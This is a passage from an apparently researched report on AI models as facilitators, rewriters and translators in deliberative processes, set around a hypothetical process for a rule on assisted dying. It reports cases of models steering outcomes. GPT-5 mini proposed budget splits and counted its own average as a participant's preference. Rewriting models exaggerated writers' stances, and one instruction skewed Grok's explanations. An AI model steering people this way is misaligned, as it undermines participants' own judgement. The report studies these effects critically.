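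Twelve graduate students moderated the discussions. In some, the moderator stayed neutral. In others, the moderator read out three prepared statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and at the end, and nodded or shook their head as students spoke. Moderators with one script said that two good short papers might take less time than one long one, while those with the opposing script said that three short papers would require three different ideas. Moderators who took sides could do nothing else to influence the group, and they complained that the script left them feeling paralysed.

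The scripts worked all the same. The table gives the share of students who voted for the more popular option in each vote.

| Popular option | Neutral moderator | Moderator in favour | Moderator against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short papers, not one short and one long | 83% | 97% | 62.5% |
| A midterm and a final, not one cumulative final | 94% | 97% | 74% |

In the first vote, support for the short papers rose by 14 percentage points when the moderator favoured them and fell by 20.5 points when the moderator opposed them. A ceiling effect makes this an unfair comparison of pushing with and against the majority. Only 17 per cent of students in the neutral groups had voted against the short papers, so a moderator in favour could add at most 17 points. In the second vote, a moderator could add at most 6 points, and the 3 points in the table could easily be due to chance. Spada and Vreeland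 put less weight on this vote because the first discussion may have affected the second.

Even the results of the first vote are very uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals run from just above zero to 28 points for the rise, and from just above zero to 41 for the fall. They also assume that students voted independently, although members of a group heard the same moderator and each other. If votes within a group were correlated at only 0.1, both intervals would be about a sixth wider and would include zero. The effect of a moderator against the popular option is more certain than these intervals suggest. When Spada and Vreeland allowed for students' views before the discussion, they estimated this effect at 23 points, with much greater precision. The estimated effect of a moderator in favour dropped to 7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

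None of this changed the coursework, because the short papers won even among students whose moderator opposed them. If support had started at 60 per cent, a fall of 20.5 points would have reversed the vote.

Each statement combined an endorsement with an argument, so the experiment can't separate deference from persuasion. A student who changed sides after hearing a sound point about exam preparation had a reason to, so this is a less clear case of steering. But the moderator gave reasons for only one side.

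Another result is more relevant to restricting mediators to facilitation, because it concerns a procedural rule that expresses no opinion. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a strict turn-taking rule. Nobody could speak twice until everyone had been offered a turn, and each turn had a time limit. In the first vote, the rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, whether or not the moderator took sides. It had no clear effect in the second vote, perhaps because so few students were in the minority.

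The rule's estimated effect was about as large as that of open advocacy, though most people would call the rule fair because it gave the minority a hearing. An AI facilitator that enforced turn-taking more strictly in some groups than in others could change votes without expressing a view.

### Leaders with views of their own

Moderators outside the classroom rarely read from a script. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off Central Africa. The UN Development Programme organised the deliberation. The discussion leaders were randomly selected from civil society leaders and public officials, and some led more than one group. This let the researchers estimate that over a third of the variation between groups was associated with the leader.

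Part of that share is due to chance, and it does not mean that leaders decided a third of the questions. If ten leaders with no influence each ran three groups, differences between leaders would still account for about 31 per cent of the variation on average. Stronger evidence of influence is that opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences. Humphreys and colleagues recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups might have influenced the leaders instead. The researchers think this is unlikely because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easy to influence.

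Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that facilitators affected the results of a nationwide deliberation in Tanzania. They invited a representative sample of voters to discuss in small groups what to do with newly discovered natural gas, and to question experts. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the revenue and for selling the gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home.

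The choice of moderators may explain the difference. The leaders in São Tomé were public figures with their own views. James Fishkin, one of the researchers in Tanzania, developed the Deliberative Poll, which Spada and Vreeland say uses professional moderators instructed to be neutral. If such training works, facilitators need not have much influence, and the São Tomé figure reflects the risk of using untrained ones.

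However, comparing groups under different facilitators cannot detect an influence that all the facilitators share. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators may all favour consensus because of their training in conflict resolution, which might be why opinions tend not to polarise in Deliberative Polls but do in laboratory groups without a moderator.

Calling someone a moderator does little to ensure that they only facilitate. In 2009, Spada attended weekly meetings of the council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, that ran participatory budgeting, a process in which residents help allocate public money. Moderators there interrupted, shouted, manipulated the agenda and warned that critics of the city government would get no funding for their projects.

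A person who takes over a job from the model also gains the influence that comes with it. Suppose the organisers of the assisted-dying process stop the model from drafting and ask a member of staff to write the rule. If the 200 participants can only accept or refuse the text, the staff member has the same power as the school superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's model of budget votes. Restricting the model can therefore shift power to the organisers, unless participants can write and amend the text themselves.

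### What changes when the moderator is a model

Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators may influence them, finding out moderators' preferences in advance, pairing moderators who hold opposing views, and assigning moderators to groups at random. A warning should work just as well when the moderator is a model. Checking a model's preferences is less useful, because its stated opinions only moderately predict how it edits text.

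Pairing moderators and assigning them at random can offset their biases only if those biases differ, so neither helps if organisers use one model throughout. The Yale experiment is closer to this situation than the São Tomé forums are, because moderators on the same side read the same words to every group. Spada and Vreeland found no differences between the twelve moderators and attributed this to the script.

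The method that revealed the leaders' influence in São Tomé also does not work if the same model runs every group. None of the variation between groups can then be due to a difference in moderator, however strongly the model steers the discussion. To measure the model's influence, organisers would have to leave it out of some groups or use a different moderator in them.

Human and AI moderators also draw their authority from different sources. A model can't offer aid or cut off funding. It can apply pressure only through the powers the organisers give it, such as controlling turns and closing a topic. But a laboratory experiment that Spada and Vreeland cite found that moderators had more influence when participants saw them as more expert. People who believe that a model knows the medicine and the law may give its questions more weight than a graduate student's.

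A model is much easier to test than a human moderator. Spada and Vreeland needed a script, a dozen moderators and a whole class to get one estimate for each vote. An organiser can replay the same recorded discussion to a model hundreds of times, reverse the opinion in a single comment, and check whether the model now asks a different question or gives the next turn to someone else. Organisers still need live groups to find out whether the model's choices change any votes, because replays don't show how people react.

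## Experiments with models that run the discussion

Researchers have run four large experiments with live groups, involving nearly 4,000 people. In three, a language model joined the group's text chat as its facilitator. In the fourth, the model talked to each person alone before the group met. No model had the job of drafting or choosing the outcome, so these experiments are the most direct evidence of what a mediator restricted to facilitation can achieve.

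### A task with a hidden right answer

In a hidden-profile task, a group has to pick the best of several options, but each member holds only some of the facts that identify it. Groups tend to do badly because they talk mostly about facts everybody already has, quiet members keep what they know to themselves, and the group settles on an early favourite. Researchers find the task useful because they know the right answer and can count which facts come up.

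Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave a task of this kind to 138 groups of three strangers. Each group had to choose between three candidates for a university post, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings out of ten. All members could see four of the ten ratings, and each could also see two that the others could not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each. But based on the ratings each member could see, A looked best to one, B to another and C to the third. After at least five minutes of chat, the members voted separately, and they earned a bonus only if all three chose A.

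Some groups had no facilitator, some had a shared one whose messages everyone saw, and in the rest each member had a private one. The facilitator was GPT-5. After each new message, it scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that kind of message. It had access to the candidates' ratings only through the chat, but the shared facilitator's instructions listed which member held which kinds of information, such as the ratings for teaching. Organisers of a value-setting process will rarely know that about their participants.

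Fifteen of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) voted unanimously for A without a facilitator, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) with either kind of facilitator.

Under this measure of success, a group with two votes for A and one for B fails, just like a group that agreed on C. The odds ratios Córdova and colleagues report for unanimity imply the following numbers of groups.

| Facilitator | All chose A | All chose the same wrong candidate | Split vote |
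|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private, one for each member | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared | 26 | 12 | 8 |

When groups were unanimous, they were right 65 per cent of the time without a facilitator, 70 per cent with private facilitators and 68 per cent with a shared one. Facilitators therefore made groups much more likely to agree, but hardly changed how often their agreement was correct. About three-quarters of the additional unanimous groups chose A, compared with the third expected if they had agreed at random, so the effect was more than conformity. But groups that decided by majority might have gained much less, because some of the 23 split groups may have had two votes for A.

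Better sharing of information explains little of the gain. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the privately held facts about A, against 1.7 in groups without one. Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best candidate. If groups with a shared facilitator had turned that knowledge into unanimous votes only as often as unaided groups did, about 36 per cent of them would have succeeded, so better sharing accounts for roughly 3 of the 24 percentage points. For private facilitators the same calculation gives 32 per cent, which is no gain. Some of these estimates rest on only three or four groups, but the facilitator seems to have helped mainly by getting members to turn what they knew into a unanimous vote.

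The summaries may be the reason. The model was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. Since the best candidate was by definition the one with the most exceptional ratings, each summary was a running score. The experiment can't confirm this, because nearly everyone received a summary and many people also received the other kinds of message. Candidate A was also the right answer in every group, and the example summary in the instructions listed A first, so a slight preference for the first option would look like better judgement.

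### More facts but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) used a harder hidden-profile task, in which 281 groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were 30 facts about the cities, some good, some bad and some neutral. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, the full list gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only 14 or 15 of the facts, and every member's selection made Myloria look best.

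Each group had ten minutes and received either no support, a single message asking members to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitator was another recruited participant, not a professional. Both facilitators had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to act as a "scoreboard" of pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group about every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

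Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without support, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. They mentioned 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. The gain came at least partly from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators.

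| Share of groups in which... | No support | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| the group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

None of this produced better decisions. The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. The extra facts rarely changed which city had the higher score, and when the score did favour Eldoron, most groups still chose another city. Good and bad points about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were more closely related to the final choice than points about Eldoron were.

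Differences between the two studies may explain their different results. The facilitator in the hiring task achieved most of its gain by increasing unanimity. The city task left little room for this, because all five members reported the same decision in about 90 per cent of groups. The hiring groups also began with one member who favoured the right candidate, while everyone in the city groups began with the same wrong favourite. GPT-5 may also have helped, as it is a newer model and chose when to speak. On present evidence, a facilitator can reliably get more people to contribute, but whether the group then decides better depends on the task.

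### Dividing real money between charities

Choosing a rule about assisted dying has more in common with dividing a budget between good causes than with finding the candidate with the most exceptional ratings. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 participants to help divide $7,200 between nine charities. In each of three rounds, groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to split a budget between three of the charities. Members stated their preferred split before and after. The more closely a group agreed, the more weight its choice had in the final payout.

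A first study, with 204 people, compared three models that had only a short instruction to help the group reach an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitation strategies. The summarising facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The principles-based facilitator spoke only when it detected a specific problem, such as a silent member or a quick agreement that nobody had justified. It had instructions not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas, and the summarising facilitator had an explicit instruction not to suggest allocations.

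Neither strategy increased agreement detectably more than discussion without a facilitator. On a 0–100 scale, agreement rose by 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with the summarising one and 26 with the principles-based one. But the task left little room for improvement, since all three members ended with identical splits in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator. The study therefore can't show whether a facilitator would help people who remain far apart.

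Participants did not speak more equally either. The variance in messages per member was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising one and 2.1 with the principles-based one. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages of their own when a facilitator was present. After each round, participants rated whether they had felt heard, and the average score was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one.

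Most people still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Part of this majority is unsurprising, because people chose among two facilitated rounds and one unfacilitated round, so random choices would have favoured facilitation two to one. Parisi and colleagues are right to warn against judging a facilitator by how much people like it. If the organisers of the assisted-dying process asked the 200 participants whether the model had helped everyone to be heard, they could get an enthusiastic yes even if the same few people had done most of the talking.

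### The share that fell by 5.5 points

Some charities received different amounts when a facilitator was present. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The larger drop is about a sixth of the roughly 33% that each charity would get in an equal three-way split. Participants could not have noticed the difference because each group discussed the charity only once.

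Parisi and colleagues describe this result as exploratory. They designed the study to measure agreement and did not plan the sample size for analysing individual charities. Nine charities and two strategies make 18 comparisons, of which about one should look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. The reported p-value is below 0.001, which would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons.

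A more serious concern is that the test may have treated members of the same group as independent observations. Each average rests on about 75 groups, or 225 people, but members of the same group usually ended with nearly the same split. If the test counted each person separately, it overstated the certainty, and a probability of 0.001 could really be about 0.06. The two falls also do not independently confirm each other, because both are measured against the same unfacilitated rounds. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both strategies would appear to reduce its share.

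Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating people's proposals. In their account, when a facilitator restates one member's extreme split, the numbers anchor the discussion and seem more legitimate. As evidence, they report larger shifts for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more. But chance would produce the same pattern, because averages of more variable amounts fluctuate more. The explanation also fits poorly with the fact that the fall was larger under the principles-based facilitator, whose main job was to ask questions, not to recap.

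The facilitator's questions could also have had an effect. The principles-based facilitator most often stepped in when a group agreed without giving reasons. In one unfacilitated discussion, a participant called the women's fund "too vague". A charity with a less concrete purpose may do worse when people have to justify their choices. This is speculation, but if it is right, asking everyone for reasons can also favour one side.

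The transcripts show how a facilitator could steer a group, but they are weaker evidence of how much these models did so. In one discussion from the first study, a participant had given two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20, while another had given the animal charities 50 each. Gemini pointed out that the second split could leave the orphans with nothing. It later asked whether the group would accept that split, but also invited anyone to argue for a small share for the orphans. All three participants accepted the split. The numbers came from participants, but Gemini turned them into a proposal for the group.

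GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion. Before anyone had stated a preference, it offered three splits, and one participant picked the second. The model then averaged the numbers it had so far and asked the group to accept the result. When that participant accepted, it counted its own average as the participant's preference and included it in the next average. This is a small-scale version of the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in. GPT-5 mini also asked for changes of no more than five points, which makes a proposal harder to amend. All this followed from an instruction to help the group towards an exact split.

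### Questions before the discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model that people talked to before a group discussion and that took no part in the discussion itself. The 1,173 participants, all in the United States, discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants talked to the model, some wrote answers to a fixed set of similar questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then held their discussions in groups of three for ten minutes.

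The model's instructions were unusually strict about neutrality. It was told not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the person's view, or try to make that view less extreme. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, what the person knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It could mention one competing consideration but not a series of objections. If someone asked for a fact, it had to suggest looking it up.

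The groups that had talked to the model went on to have better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had answered the fixed questions. The scores come from the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages on criteria such as how well people justify their demands and whether they respect counterarguments. Only groups whose members had begun on opposite sides improved. This is encouraging, since disagreement is the reason to discuss assisted dying in the first place. The fixed questions had no detectable effect on quality, and they left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

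The same AI model that held the conversations also scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kinds of arguments it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of a second Google model, which mostly agreed, and against human ratings of 108 messages, which correlated with its scores at 0.70. The scores are therefore unlikely to be meaningless, but they could still be biased by a few tenths of a standard deviation.

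Before the discussion began, 30 per cent of people who talked to the model had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who answered the fixed questions and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, however, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the model led people to change their opinions earlier but did not systematically steer them.

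This is the best evidence so far that a facilitator can be neutral, but it covers only three policies and one carefully instructed model. Each combination of policy and condition had only about 130 people, so the study could easily have missed a shift of a few per cent of the scale. Such a shift would still matter if one model spoke to all 200 participants.

One conversation shows how hard it is to separate a question from an argument. A participant supported work requirements on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society, and remarked that health creates wealth. The model asked how the principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. The participant found the reasoning "somewhat circular", told the group that the policy might be unfair to people in poor health, and became slightly less in favour of it. The model had followed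 its instructions and used the participant's own words, but its question also raised one of the main objections to the policy.

### From right answers to questions of value

The two hidden-profile studies show that a facilitator can draw out what people know, and the hiring task shows that it can help them agree. Both benefits are harder to interpret when there is no right answer. If the 200 participants became unanimous about the assisted-dying rule, nobody could check whether they had found the best rule or dropped reasonable objections. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for decisions without a correct answer.

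These two studies also provide almost no evidence about directional bias. There is no reason to expect a model to favor Eldoron over Myloria, but it may well favor one side on assisted dying. The charity and policy studies could have detected such a bias. One found a possible shift, which needs to be replicated, and the other found no difference in participants' final positions.

The benefits that most clearly carry over to mediation are broader participation and better arguments between people who disagree. No group in the four experiments had to write a shared text, so the results don't show whether a facilitator can help opposed people find wording that both accept. The experiments also didn't compare the models with professional human facilitators.

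### Which acts are closest to drafting

The experiments treat facilitation as a whole, but some parts of it give the model much more influence than others. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish process interventions, which organise the discussion, from content interventions, which add the facilitator's own judgements or ideas.

Reminding a quiet member to speak is among the safest things an AI mediator can do, especially if a simple count of messages triggers the reminder. Anyone can check the count, and the member decides what to say. Reminders can still change the outcome, as Spada and Vreeland's turn-taking rule did, but a rule that applies equally to everyone doesn't depend on the model's opinions. The drawback is mainly social. Some participants in the GPT-4o experiment disliked being singled out, a risk that Wang and Dow also raise. Private reminders avoid the embarrassment, but the rest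 of the group can't see them. In the hiring experiment, participants rated the shared facilitator more highly than the private ones, and some complained that members received different messages.

Organisers could remove the model's discretion over open questions by giving everyone the same list, but fixed questions didn't improve the discussion in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Questions seem to help only when the model responds to what a person has just said, which also lets it choose which objections to raise. Organisers who want this benefit therefore have to accept some risk that the model will steer the discussion, but they could test for steering by comparing the questions it asks supporters and opponents.

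A facilitator that plays devil's advocate adds content to the discussion, even though the role looks like a neutral procedure. The GPT-5 facilitator had to choose a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for it. In a discussion about assisted dying, it would have to decide which minority position deserved a defence, and it would always argue against the leading view.

Recaps are even closer to drafting, because summarising a moral disagreement requires interpretation, while listing exceptional ratings requires little. Suppose some participants want the assistant to explain the law, some want it to mention palliative care first, and one suggests asking the user which they would prefer. A recap that describes "two main views" leaves out the third option just before the group decides. Participants could correct it, but they have little time and a lot to read. In the first charity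 study, Gemini wrote about 4.6 times as many words as the three participants combined, and GPT-5 mini wrote about 5.8 times as many.

Restating numbers, averaging them and asking the group to accept the result amounts to drafting, even if the organisers call it facilitation. Participants may ask for this kind of help, as some who commented on the summarising facilitator wanted more guidance from it, such as concrete options. A developer who followed such feedback would gradually turn the facilitator into a drafter.

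Some designs limit what the facilitator can add. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that requires human involvement in most AI interventions during live discussions. When a message seems toxic, the platform sends it to human supervisors, who decide what to do. Some of its prompts to speak include the arguments the group has discussed least, which people have checked beforehand. The assisted-dying process could limit recaps in a similar way, by showing each proposal in its proposer's words and leaving participants to combine proposals or put one to the vote.

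## Experiments with models that reword, explain or translate

Suppose a participant in the assisted-dying process writes, "It should probably explain the law, but not to someone who sounds desperate." A model could reword this comment, add background for other readers or translate it. These tasks look harmless because the view is still the participant's own and nobody votes on the model's text. Researchers have measured what happens to opinions in all three cases.

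### Rewording with instructions to keep the meaning

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models shift the opinions in the texts they edit. Their experiments imitated features like the one LinkedIn offered for more than two years to improve users' posts. The models either turned single sentences from the internet into posts or improved tweets.

To score the opinions, they used text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, of those labelled "against". A new text scores closer to 1 the more it resembles the "in favour" average and closer to 0 the more it resembles the "against" average. Five classifiers, each with a different embedding model, scored every text, and the more accurate classifiers were given more weight. The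 sample had equal numbers of posts from each side, so a model that only made every post more emphatic would show little bias on average.

A post can resemble supporters' tweets without expressing more support, though. Models tend to make posts more cheerful, and if a topic's supporters write more cheerfully than its opponents, that alone would raise the score. Tone might also explain why the models favoured atheism when asked but edited posts against it, since religious posts may be warmer. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, the scores moved as expected, and the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The scores therefore do respond to opinion, but tone could still account for part of the shift.

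A model might turn the comment about the law into "The assistant should explain the law clearly and respond with care to anyone in distress." The new version is better written, but it omits "probably" and turns the exception into advice about manner, so the comment now supports explaining the law to everyone.

### Writers rarely correct the model

One safeguard is to let participants approve the AI's version of their views before anyone else sees it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these, which participants could edit until they felt it reflected their opinion. They changed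 it only 23 per cent of the time, usually very little. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

On scales from 0 to 100, readers who knew nothing about the AI rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme, but they approved the text anyway.

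A pop-up warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Röttger and colleagues had more success when they generated several versions and used models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's view. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59 to 49 per cent, and the method relied on models to judge the versions as well as write them.

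The writers had little at stake, and people setting a real rule might check more carefully. A mediator would also usually start from a finished comment, which reduces distortion. Averaged over 20 scales, the distortion was about 5 or 6 points when the model had the writer's full paragraph and 10.5 when it had only a rating.

Exaggeration also differs from directional bias. If a model moves each of 200 comments 0.045 away from the middle of the scale, the average stays the same when the two sides are equal in number and shifts by only 0.009 when they split 120 to 80. But the group will look more divided than it is, and people may give up on a compromise that most of them would accept.

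Moderate views seem especially easy to lose. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave models a debate proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Each model wrote an argument for that position and then, without access to the earlier exchange, read the argument and tried to identify the position. Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 per cent of the time by default. GPT-5.4 almost always recovered "agree strongly" but recovered "agree" only 15 per cent of the time, mostly because it mistook mild agreement for strong agreement. When the researchers asked it to check its work against the intended position and gave it more room to reason, its overall rate rose from 59 to 78 per cent.

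This test is harsher than ordinary rewording because the model starts from a label and has to invent the moderation itself. On the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", GPT-5.4 sometimes started from "agree" and ended at "disagree". That is still worrying for a process that sets rules for AI, but Liu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it gives little indication of how often such reversals happen.

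### Better conversations without changed minds

An earlier experiment was much more encouraging. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in the United States in October 2022 and paired them for online chats about gun regulation with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one partner three ways to rephrase every other message. One restated the other person's point, another acknowledged that people can reasonably disagree, and the third only made the message more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion two-thirds of the time.

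The writer's partner benefited most. If the writer had received at least one set of suggestions, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and was 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents. In chats that ran their full length, the increase in willingness was about 6 points. Neither partner changed their views on guns more than people in ordinary chats did. The researchers found no trace of the benefits nearly three months later.

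These results are compatible with the bias Tsirtsis and colleagues found, because Argyle and colleagues measured people's attitudes, not the opinions in their messages. They checked that the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals, but a message about background checks stays on that topic whether it supports or opposes them. A small shift in a few messages might also change attitudes too little to detect. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted ones moved opinions only 1.4 points out of 100 further than the human-written ones.

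The assistant's design probably mattered as well. Its suggestions were about courtesy towards the other person, and writers could always refuse them. The narrow task seems to have mattered more than the option to refuse, since writers in the UK study could also edit or reject the AI's text and still approved exaggerated versions of their views.

For the 200 commenters, a change in wording can matter even if nobody changes their mind. Their comments feed into a summary and eventually a rule, so if the model has removed "probably" from fifty comments, the rule may become firmer than their authors intended.

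### When the suggestions carry an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant configured to argue for one side or the other. The assistant influenced both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

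Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found the same on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, most participants were unaware of the influence. Naaman told Scientific American that warnings before or after the task did not help. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people ready-made arguments.

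The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show what a one-sided mediator could do, and an ordinary one should have a smaller effect. Most of the experiments also concern suggestions that appear while a person is still writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people given such suggestions stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and extending the AI's. Earlier research reviewed in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) suggests that longer suggestions have more influence than short ones on the opinions people express. A tool that proposes small changes to a finished comment should therefore carry less risk than one that helps to compose it, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

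### Explanations and the instructions behind them

A model can also leave the comment unchanged and add background below it, such as the fact that many places that allow assisted dying require two doctors to assess each request, or that a person's wish to die can change over time. Both statements are accurate, but readers may take the first as a reason to explain the law freely and the second as a reason to hold back. The person who wrote the comment has no say in which one appears.

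Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the "Explain this post" button on X, which has the chatbot Grok write three short claims about a post. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, and ran each post five times using the instructions that X had published. This produced 1,170 claims, which GPT-5.4 then classified as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated runs of the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with an interval from 9 to 38.

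X's instructions to Grok contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers repeated the test with each one removed in turn. One guideline was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is slang for unapologetically frank). Adding it to the other three increased the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, neither that gap nor a smaller gap in opposition was distinguishable from zero. The posts were the same each time, so differences between them cannot explain the guideline's effect. They might have explained the original gap on its own, for example if the pro-life posts mentioned events that are easier to back up.

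The audit covers one topic and one model, and another model did the classifying. It still shows fairly clearly that organisers may find it hard to predict which side an instruction will help, since this guideline doesn't mention abortion. Restricting the model's jobs would not prevent this problem, because X wrote the instruction. The problem is easy to find and fix if organisers publish their instructions and test them one at a time.

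### What translation makes possible

The case for including translation is the strongest, because some people cannot take part at all without it. If the 200 participants divide equally between the four languages and each person speaks only one, only about a quarter of all possible pairs could understand each other without translation. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) gives the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which used automatic translation, as an example of multilingual deliberation. Translation certainly helps people take part, but none of the translation studies here measured how many did so because of it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

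Rewording can also help people whom others might overlook. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker about four times as high. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. This could make a discussion fairer if people tend to ignore hesitant writing. But the model also makes the largest changes to the contributions of the people who need the most help.

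### Unequal translation

Lerner and Yvon tested whether models translate some politicians better than others. They used speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages (420 language pairs) and compared five models' translations with the official human ones. Speeches by members of the large centre-right, centre-left and liberal groups generally scored best, while those by the radical left and by members outside any group scored worst. The pattern was much the same for all five models. The topics of the speeches explained some of the difference, but party had a separate effect for most language pairs.

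The ranking was consistent, but scores differed much less between political groups than between languages. Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English were scored from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. They averaged 41.6 for the centre-left and 39.8 for the radical left, compared with 48.7 for Spanish and 33.2 for Lithuanian. In the assisted-dying process, a participant's language might therefore affect how well others understand them much more than their opinion does. The study relied on automatic scores and left out the largest models, so organisers should test their own model and languages.

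An opinion can stay the same despite a low score or change despite a high one, so Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, looked for systematic changes in stance. One of their methods, McNemar's test, counts only the texts that change sides. If 40 comments change sides in translation and 20 go each way, the errors have no overall direction. If 30 become favourable and 10 unfavourable, chance alone would produce such an uneven split roughly once in 500 times. None of the twelve models they tested reliably preserved stance in every language direction, though a model could fail this demanding standard while doing well in most directions.

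Other results are more favourable. Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *ETHICA-MT*, found that current models mostly default to representing the source text faithfully, even in situations designed to create ethical conflicts for a translator. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) concludes that moral content can survive machine translation, but also notes earlier findings that automatic translation generally preserves meaning while distorting tone and style. The distortion matters because tone often shows how firmly a person holds a view.

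The sentence about the law could change in several small ways when translated into French. If "should" becomes "doit" instead of "devrait", a recommendation becomes an obligation. "Desperate" can mean frantic or without hope, while "désespéré" tends to mean the latter, so French readers may think of a different group of users. Larger errors also occur, as in an example from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) where "without resolve" became "with decision" in Slovenian.

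Models seem less likely than a human translator to ask what the writer meant by "desperate". *We're Cooked!* (2026) tested eight models by asking them to translate recipes without naming the target language, and described the people involved with words such as "enemy" or "neighbour". The models generally picked a language instead of asking, and the word used to describe the people influenced what the models did. Recipes are very different from medical ethics, but a model that resolves an ambiguity without saying so would be a problem in both.

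### Which checks can find a shift

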